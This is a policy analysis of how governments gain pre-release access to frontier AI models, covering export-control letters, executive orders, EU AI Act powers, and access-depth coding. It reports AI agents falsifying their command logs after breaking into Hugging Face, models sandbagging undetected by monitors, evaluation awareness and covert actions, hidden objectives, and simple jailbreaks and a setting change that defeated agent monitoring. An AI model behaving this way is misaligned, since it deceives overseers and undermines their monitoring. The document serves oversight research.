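At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by the company. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 was sold to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited set of customers with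 some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both products for everyone.

The legal instrument behind this was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. This letter's text is public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model to any foreign destination or any foreign person "wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of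 curbs on top AI models*. It was legally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban because Anthropic had no licence that evening.

Commerce's authority to issue the letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two grounds the letter cites. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is limited to those countries, but the letter covered every foreign person.

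The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user gets answers to prompts but never receives the weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and that Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such access within them. Congress would probably not need the bill if Commerce already had this power.

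Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best reply the government could make. Through distillation, users can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, so access might amount to releasing the technology slowly. The essay finds this argument weak because the export rules already exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the relevant restriction, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help somebody build a controlled item. However, the letter named the models but did not name any controlled items that their answers might help build.

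Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models by 1 July without having explained them.

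In the letter, a cabinet member cited a statute and threatened prosecution, but the power invoked was over exports. As quoted, the letter gave no official a right to examine either model, so this episode should not be coded as an enforceable power of access. The government did not need such a right, because Anthropic had already spent weeks before the launch working with American officials and UK AISI to attack Fable's safeguards. The authorities had reportedly raised no objection to the release. The letter therefore did not punish a refusal to give access. It did show that the government could take a product off the market within hours, so Anthropic's agreement with CAISI belongs at level 3 from that date.

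Whether the letter was lawful doesn't matter much for that code, because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening, but it matters more for the future. If a court ruled that remote access is not an export, the government would lose this threat, and a coder would have to ask what others it had. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the threat would have a much stronger legal basis, though it would still concern exports and not testing.

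### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. The accounts of how the government was involved differ in a way that affects the code:

- OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
- Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relied on reporting by The Information.
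- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, put the number of partners at roughly 20 and wrote that the government had approved each name.

Sharing a list with officials gives them much less control than letting them approve each name on it. Altman's memo is the better evidence because he was telling his own employees how the arrangement would work. None of the three accounts mentions a letter, a licence or an order addressed to OpenAI. The legal instrument should therefore be coded as "none reported", whatever a coder might conclude from the headline of ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

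Executive Order 14409 doesn't supply a legal instrument. It provides for choosing trusted partners together, which resembles what happened in the restricted rollout, but on 26 June officials were still designing the framework. Quartz (2026) judged that the rollout went beyond the voluntary review in the order.

OpenAI's decision was arguably voluntary in the ordinary sense. Anthropic had released its first Mythos model in stages in April, before anyone told it to, and OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at finding software flaws. OpenAI also had something to gain from the preview, which it described as the strongest path to broader availability within weeks.

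The main evidence against coding OpenAI's compliance as voluntary is a phone call. After OpenAI had told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Information. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI also publicly objected to the process while complying with it, writing that it should not become "the long-term default", which suggests the company disliked the arrangement.

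Level 3 is the better code, with the label "reported" because only one outlet reported the call. The call was about the release, but access for testing took place alongside it. Quartz described CAISI evaluating the model and OpenAI sending technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Pressure over a release is hard to separate in practice from pressure over access, because a developer that needs officials' approval to launch cannot realistically refuse to let them examine the model. A coder who does treat the two as separate would leave OpenAI at level 2.

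### The August 2026 framework

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described tests of offensive cyber capability that the government invites companies to take. An official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

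Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were still waiting for details of the framework, hours before the White House was due to brief them. People familiar with the plans expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from left and right was by then asking for the text, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got.

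The framework exists, but its terms are unknown, and a company's presence at the briefing doesn't show that it signed up. A coder should therefore enter only a dated note, "framework final, text unpublished at 10 September 2026", and keep each developer at its previous level until the developer or the government confirms that the developer has joined. Before relying on that note, a coder should check whether a text has since been published. If it has, the clauses to read first are those on what happens to a developer that declines or withdraws.

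Ropes & Gray predicted in June that the scheme would become less voluntary with use. The firm argued that once most companies adopt a voluntary standard, it becomes the normal standard of care, and any company that stays out faces informal pressure and reputational damage. The report about Meta fits this, since a company can be a conspicuous holdout only once its rivals have joined. But the report is weak evidence of the order's own effect, because the five participants were already giving access before Trump signed it.

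### Where the law compels access

The EU has the clearest power of this kind. Its AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Three of the Act's articles matter for access.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation providers must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Commission can request access for this through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access, ignores a request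 for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

That satisfies the test for level 4. But under the Act's text, the Commission probably could not use Article 92 on an unreleased model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before that point.

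Some rules do apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, which can happen well before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. These rules give the Commission early notice of a model and, after release, a basis for demanding records of how the developer built it. They don't clearly give it access to an unreleased model. The answer is less certain for an unreleased update to a model already on sale, because the Commission could treat the two as one model. The code should be level 4, with "no" for power before release and a note that lawyers could dispute it.

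China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launching a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and give technical support, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The code is level 4 and "yes", but only for services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures exempt a model that a company develops and uses in-house. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, so the high code for legal basis is not evidence that Chinese officials learn more about dangerous capabilities than British officials do.

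In the United States, access as a condition of release exists only in bills. The most far-reaching is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part. On request, they would have to hand over materials that could include code, training data and the model's weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. If the bill became law, the coding for the United States would change to level 4 and "yes".

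The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) still presented federal testing requirements as something Congress might consider. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The Research Service also names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations before deployment but relies on independent auditors, so it would not give a government its own access to a model. Coders should leave all such bills out of the current code and use them only in scenarios in which Congress acts.

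### Duties to report are not access

Many rules require a company to tell the government about a model but not to let officials use it. A report contains what the developer found and chose to write down. With access, officials can run tests that the developer didn't think of or would rather not have run.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is the case coders are most likely to get wrong, because it was mandatory and concerned testing but gave the government no right to the models. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on the training of very large models, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own red-team tests. The government would have received results, similar to what US AISI got from Britain on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but US AISI's agreements with OpenAI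 and Anthropic, which were not compelled, outlived it.

State laws are similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state office. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires safety documents and incident reports. Both laws carry penalties, but they require disclosure rather than government access to models before release.

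The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally weaker because nobody can enforce it in court. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor might see a great deal, but one hired by the company is not a government body. The October 2026 demand that AI companies report incidents is also not coded as access, because an incident report usually arrives after something has gone wrong, often with a model already in use.

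These reporting duties should be coded in a separate column. They can help a government decide which models to ask for, and a false report can expose a company to penalties that a vague answer to a voluntary question would not. But including them in the legal-basis code would make it appear that the United States had compelled access in 2024, which it never had.

### Does compulsion produce better access?

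The levels measure how strongly a developer is bound, and a higher level is not necessarily better for the government. People who favour voluntary access argue that it gets developers to cooperate, and quickly. Seven months after UK AISI was founded, it tested an American model. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission had to wait two more years for the power to evaluate a model. Cooperation matters because a model is difficult to test without its developer's help. The institutes that tested o1 had to work around faulty tool use in an early version, and a company that wanted the test to succeed could have warned them about it. Developers have also supplied versions with reduced safeguards and sent staff to answer questions, which a legal right to "access" alone might not secure.

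This is decent evidence that voluntary access can produce useful tests. It doesn't show that compelled access would have produced worse ones, because the countries that test the most American models have never tried compelling it.

The usual objection is that a tester who needs the developer's consent to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. The published record gives this worry only limited support. The joint report on the upgraded Claude said that testers could routinely get past its safeguards, and UK AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra were unwelcome enough for OpenAI to point out that the public version was different. But UK AISI may have withheld its biology results on the two 2024 models for security or partly out of tact, and an outsider can't tell which. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, with which it had no agreement to lose, is a weak comparison because American officials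 have other reasons to be hard on a Chinese competitor. A draft report alongside its published version would be better evidence, as would a former tester's account of what changed between them.

The evidence is firmer for a simpler objection, that voluntary schemes miss some models and developers. Britain did not get access to Claude 3 before its release in 2024, and Meta reportedly stayed out of American testing until at least June 2026. The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 will have the same gap if major developers decline to take part. A law requiring access would close the gap, at least for companies that want to sell in the country that passes it.

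A law can't guarantee effort. A developer under compulsion might provide an ordinary account on the last permitted day, answer each question literally and volunteer nothing. Technical guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 suggests how this could happen. It set pass marks, including one that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it ought not to answer. A company can train a model to reach a mark like that and leave everything else about it unchanged. The European powers, four months old in early December 2026, are too new to show whether providers there will do only the minimum. The AI Act allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before making a formal demand, apparently in anticipation of this risk.

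Agreements under pressure may combine the faults of voluntary and compelled access, because the developer can't comfortably refuse and the government follows no set procedure. Just Security warned that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic, which had let officials test Fable 5 and then lost it because of a letter that gave no specifics, said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Another company could conclude from Anthropic's experience that giving early access brings no protection, and share less. But OpenAI cooperated two weeks later. It previewed its model, sent its engineers to Washington and accepted a customer list that it disliked. With one company's experience supporting each response to pressure, a scenario writer can defend either and should probably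 write both.

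## Coding depth: how much of the model the government can examine

The depth code records how much of a model a government can examine, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each entry applies to one model and one government. Depth is coded separately from the legal basis, which explains why a developer gives access, because two governments with identical agreements can receive very different access. One may get the same chat window as a paying customer, while the other gets a version that answers every question and shows its reasoning.

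| Level | What government staff can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Documents only | Read what the developer has written, without using the model | Whether the developer's case for safety has gaps |
| 1. Ordinary queries | Send requests to the model with its safeguards on, and see what a customer would see | How the product behaves and how easily its safeguards give way |
| 2. Open queries | Send requests with the safeguards reduced or removed and the reasoning traces visible | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and some of its reasons |
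| 3. Fine-tuning or internals | Train the model further, or inspect the numbers inside it as it works | Abilities and tendencies that ordinary answers can hide |
| 4. Weights or staff inside | Run the weights in a setting the government controls, or work inside the developer with its records | Whatever the staff have the skill to test, or how the company uses and guards its models |

A coder enters the highest level that the evidence supports. Either visible reasoning traces or reduced safeguards are enough for level 2, because either gives testers more than a customer gets, but the notes should state which the testers had. If a source says only that a government "had access" to use a model, the entry is "at least 1". Formal and actual depth go in separate columns, so the European Commission's power to demand source code counts only as formal depth until somebody reports that the Commission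 has used it.

### From documents to weights

A government that has only documents depends on the developer's account of the model. The most useful document is probably a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case might set a target, such as keeping the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year, and then argue step by step that the model meets it. A reader can spot a missing step, or a test that doesn't support the claim based on it, but can't rerun the test. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, where critics say they give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most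 practitioners think they do.

Once officials can use the model, they can do black-box testing, in which they send it inputs and study the outputs without seeing how it produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves and it can be done on a model of any design. At level 1, officials can find out what a customer could get from the model, including with jailbreaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that query limits can leave testers with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

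At level 2, the model refuses much less or not at all. Developers call a version without refusal training "helpful-only". Testers may also see the model's full reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full trace helps testers judge whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill, misread the instructions or deliberately held back. This is still black-box testing, since testers see only text.

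Fine-tuning goes further. It changes a finished model's weights by training it on a small set of additional examples. A tester who suspects that safety training has hidden an ability rather than removed it can fine-tune the model on solved problems that require the ability and see whether it returns. This gives a better estimate of the most the model can do, and of what someone who stole the weights could get it to do.

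Testers can start inspecting a model's internals with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time. A tester who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98<sup>50</sup>) of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the 2% from a single query, at least if the answer is short and the tester knows what to look for.

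Deeper inspection covers activations and gradients. Activations are the values a model computes as it processes a text, and gradients show how its output would change if its internal numbers changed slightly. Testing with full access to these internals is called white-box testing, and testing with partial access is called grey-box testing. For example, testers can train a probe, a small program that recognises a pattern in the activations, to detect whether a model is treating a situation as a test.

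In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, whose weights are not public. A coder should therefore require strong evidence before entering level 3 on the basis of white-box access. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, the scores the filters assigned and details of known weaknesses. That is deep access to the safeguards but not to the model, so it supports level 2 with a note.

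A government that has the weights on machines it controls can run all these tests as often as its hardware allows. It can also do so without showing the developer its questions, which matters when the questions are secret. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every government reaches level 4 on the day of release, but only a government that received the weights earlier had pre-deployment access.

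### Staff inside the developer

A government could also reach level 4 by placing its own people inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this arrangement for independent evaluators, who usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. They can interview engineers, read incident reports and test the systems the company uses to supervise its own AI agents, none of which they could do through an online connection to a model.

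In March 2026, one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that anyone was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Simple jailbreaks also reliably fooled the monitors.

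That July and August, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI tools that helped analyze it cost roughly $400,000 to run. The records were unreliable because agents had learned to falsify the log of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The investigators also could not query the model involved.

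The OpenAI case shows that a higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. The investigators had employee-like access to transcripts and staff but could not use the model, as customers can. A coder should therefore mark each level as present, absent or unknown, and report the highest one present. At level 4, the coder should also note whether the government has the weights or has people inside the company, because the weights don't show how the company supervises its agents, and people inside may not be able to test the model.

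Neither investigation gave any government access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes access for governments from access for independent evaluators and for cybersecurity researchers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but a government that only reads the evaluators' report is at level 0, because all it has is a document. The level would change if the government's own officials joined the team.

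### How published access levels differ

Researchers were classifying kinds of access before the American agreements of 2024. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager studied structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy distinguished sampling a model's answers from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying it.

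*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have white-box access and information about how the developer built the model. With black-box access, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs reflects their own assumptions. Explanations based on outputs alone can also misidentify the causes of those outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens much black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. That is a fair criticism of questionnaires, but less so of agent tasks, in which testers watch what a model does.

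Charnock and colleagues used these ideas to define three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Hurel and colleagues adopted the labels four months later but assigned some items to different levels.

| What the tester gets | Depth level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
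|---|---|---|---|
| The model's final answers | 1 | AL1 | AL1 |
| The developer's standing instructions to the model | 0 | AL1 | AL2 |
| Full reasoning traces | 2 | AL1 | AL2 |
| Log-probabilities | 3 | AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | 3 | AL2 | AL2 |
| Full access to activations | 3 | AL3 | AL3 |
| The weights themselves | 4 | Not listed | AL3 |

The schemes treat reasoning traces differently partly because they serve different purposes. Charnock and colleagues were interpreting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Because the code requires traces and lightly safeguarded versions of the model for monitoring after release, they inferred that evaluators should get both before release too, and put them in AL1. Hurel and colleagues were mapping security risks, and traces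 can help someone copy a model. The depth scale sorts access by what a government can find out, so it puts traces above ordinary answers but below internals.

A coder can't convert "AL1 access" into a depth level without knowing which scheme the writer used. AL1 would usually mean level 2 under Charnock's scheme and level 1 under RUSI's. The AL labels also cover documents, and Charnock's include a minimum testing period, which belongs in the timing code. Coding from what the testers received is safer than coding from the label. Some standards are too vague to show what that was. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, specifies only "sufficient technical access" to whatever the evaluators are assessing.

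RUSI's paper also excludes government regulators from its scope, and Google supported the project. The paper's list of what each kind of access includes is still useful, but its risk ratings may not suit an agency with its own secure facilities.

### Does deeper access change what testers find?

The best experiment would give many similar teams the same flawed model, vary only their access, and count how often teams with each level of access found the flaw. Marks and colleagues came fairly close in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: doing whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward. Four teams that didn't know about the objective then searched the model for problems. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model,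 did not.

The result is striking, but one failed team is weak evidence. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It supports giving testers more than query access, but not any particular step on the depth scale.

The value of reasoning traces is easier to isolate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports METR's finding that monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could read an agent's reasoning, up from 52% when they could not. The gain for a government tester could be larger or smaller, because measuring what a new model can do is a different task from detecting an agent's bad behaviour.

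Other experiments concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one that the company ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The baselines differ, so the rates are comparable only within each pair. Both results suggest that o3 took fewer covert actions when it thought it might be in a test. A tester who could read o3's reasoning but not edit it might suspect this, but could not test it in the same way.

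Even the full trace may leave things out. Anthropic analysed the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model's text expressed such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%. A tester at level 2 would have had only the lower figure. However, a pattern in the activations is not proof of what a model has recognised, and Anthropic was studying its own model with its own tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also has a professional interest in deeper access. Its examples show that internals can reveal things that text doesn't, but not how often a government with level 3 access would reach a different conclusion from one with level 2.

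Reasoning traces may also become less useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors designed to catch this. If the trend continues, a government will learn less from level 2 access in 2028 than it did in 2025. The definition of the level should stay the same so that codes from different years remain comparable, but a scenario can make the same access less informative over time.

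Test results can also depend on which checkpoints the government receives. During one stage of o3's training, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal, can also show up midway through training and then stop being visible, though it may still be present. A tester who has only the final version might miss changes that several checkpoints could reveal. The number of checkpoints doesn't change the depth level, but the notes should record how many the government received.

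### Testing before and after safeguards

Level 2 usually tells a government more about danger than level 1, but it can't replace level 1. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that governments need results from both versions of a model. The version without safeguards shows roughly how much harm somebody could do by getting past them or stealing the weights. The version with safeguards shows whether they work. Each result means little without the other:

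- If the model has no dangerous abilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests, the risk is low, even if someone later removes the safeguards.
- A model that has no dangerous abilities but refuses poorly may be safe to release. However, the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.
- A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be safe to offer online with restrictions. Its developer has to protect the weights and be careful about letting customers fine-tune it.
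- If the model is dangerous and refuses poorly, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

A government that tests only the safeguarded version can't distinguish the first case from the third, because the model refuses in both. If it tests only the unsafeguarded version, it can't distinguish the third from the fourth. Even if it tests both, a good result is provisional, since testers may have missed a jailbreak.

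A version without safeguards may not exist. Developers sometimes train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, in which case they have to build a helpful-only version specially for the test. Labels can also be misleading. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta published tests of models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests, and that Anthropic did not define how often its "low-refusal" versions refused. A coder should look for a reported refusal rate before accepting that the safeguards were off.

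In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that government agencies and independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get versions without them. NIST's May 2026 statement about reduced safeguards suggests this has since changed in the United States.

### One model with two codes

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron, and agencies from two governments test it on the same 40 cyber tasks. Agency A uses an ordinary account to test the version planned for release. Agency B receives a helpful-only version with the filters off and the reasoning traces visible.

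| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4 | 26 |
| Tasks refused | 30 | 0 |
| Tasks attempted and failed | 6 | 14 |
| Depth code | 1 | 2 |

Agency A reports that Heron completed a tenth of the tasks, and its minister concludes that the model is poor at hacking. Agency B reports that Heron completed nearly two thirds and warns its electricity companies. Both reports are accurate, but they describe different versions of the model. A coder who wrote "tested by two governments, depth 2" would credit Agency A with knowledge it doesn't have.

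Only Agency A knows how the public version responds. If the two versions are otherwise equally capable, and the 4 tasks that A saw completed are among B's 26, the safeguards stopped 22 of the 26 tasks that Heron could do. Neither agency could have worked that out alone. If B sends its results to A, A's code stays at 1. If the developer later gives B the release version as well, B's code stays at 2, but its record now shows both levels, and B can make the comparison itself.

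### Security objections and the replies

Developers worry most about the weights leaking. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, whose weights ended up on a public file-sharing network after Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in February 2023. Partial access also carries some risk, because log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

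One reply is that most deep testing doesn't require handing over the weights. A developer can let testers fine-tune a model or read its activations through an interface while the weights stay on its servers. Testers can also work on site, using the company's computers. Fear of theft is therefore a much better argument against moving the weights to a government site than against level 3 access.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because people remember what they learn. An evaluator who visits several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another, and embedded staff may overhear things unrelated to their work. Courts can also force companies to disclose documents, as when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

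*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists precedents for managing these risks. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. At American sites that hold the most sensitive intelligence, visitors give up their electronic devices, and anyone without a security clearance has an escort. These precedents suit reading records well but fine-tuning less well, because a tester who changes a model needs more than read-only access.

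The third worry is that dangerous versions will spread. A helpful-only model is the version a criminal would most want, and testers may make it more dangerous by fine-tuning it. Unauthorised people can also gain access through ordinary accounts. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Mythos Preview without needing the weights.

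Developers can reduce this risk with accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, and logs of everything a tester does. They can also stage access. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. A government could start with open queries and ask for fine-tuning only if the results are worrying, though by then it may have little time left before release.

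Security measures can also hinder a government's testing. The logs that help a developer catch a careless tester also reveal the test questions to the developer, and those may be classified. Running the weights at a government site keeps the questions private but creates a second copy that could be stolen. Cleared staff and guarded buildings make theft harder, but a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to try. A scenario that moves a government from level 3 to level 4 by giving it a copy of the weights should specify who guards that copy and whether developers would still share weights after a leak.

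## Coding timing: when access starts and how long it lasts

Deep access is of little use if it begins the day before release. For each model and government, the coder records the stage of the model's life when access began and the number of days from then until release. Together, these give a timing level from 0 to 3.

| Level | When access begins | What a finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
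| 0. After release | Once outside users have the model | Later versions, and how possible victims protect themselves |
| 1. Too late to change it | Before release, but with no time for the developer to act on the results | The same, with a few days' more warning |
| 2. In time to respond | Before release, with time for the developer to act on the results | The safeguards, the release date and the choice of first customers |
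| 3. During development | While the developer is still training the model, or before its staff start using it in their work | The training itself, and the company's own use of the model |

Release means the day the first outside users get the model, even if there are only a few. Developers staged several launches in 2026, so the notes should also give the date of public release. Suppose a government gets a model on 1 March, selected companies get it on 15 March, and the public gets it on 15 April. The entry is 14 days, with a note that public release came 45 days after the government got access. If the government found a problem on 20 March, it would be too late for the selected companies, but the finding could still protect everyone else.

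### Too late or in time?

Levels 1 and 2 are the hardest to tell apart, because testers need part of any window to do their work before they can report to the developer. If they need three days to connect their software, seven to run the tests and two to write up the results, the developer waits 12 days for the results, however long the window is.

| Window | Days left for the developer | What it might do with them |
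|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | Release before the tests are finished |
| 14 days | 2 | Tighten a filter |
| 30 days | 18 | Train the model to refuse more, and repeat some tests |
| 90 days | 78 | Build new safeguards or retrain part of the model |

On these assumptions, the developer has nine times as long to respond with a 30-day window as with a 14-day one, although the window is only about twice as long.

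A workable rule is to enter level 2 if the developer had the findings at least seven days before release, or if there is evidence that it changed something because of them. Even a very small change meets the second condition, so the coder should record what changed in the notes. If only the start date is known, level 2 requires a start at least 19 days before release (the 12 days of testing plus the seven days), and the coder should mark the entry "inferred". Other numbers would be defensible, as long as the coder uses the same ones for every case. A source that says only that testing took place "before release" supports "at least 1".

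### The 30-day window

The best-known number in American policy on pre-release access is the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary access. The common description of it as a month of government testing before public release is wrong in two ways.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days for access but no minimum. Under the text printed in the Federal Register, developers would be able to give the government access to covered models "for a period of up to 30 days", so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

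Second, the period ends at the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", not to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also treats the access as coming before a model first goes to those partners. The two dates are easy to confuse. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, first describes the access as coming before the developer releases the model "more broadly", then explains that a narrower release to trusted partners would follow the government's access. If the partners get the model 30 days before the public, a government that got it 30 days before the partners has it for 60 days before public release.

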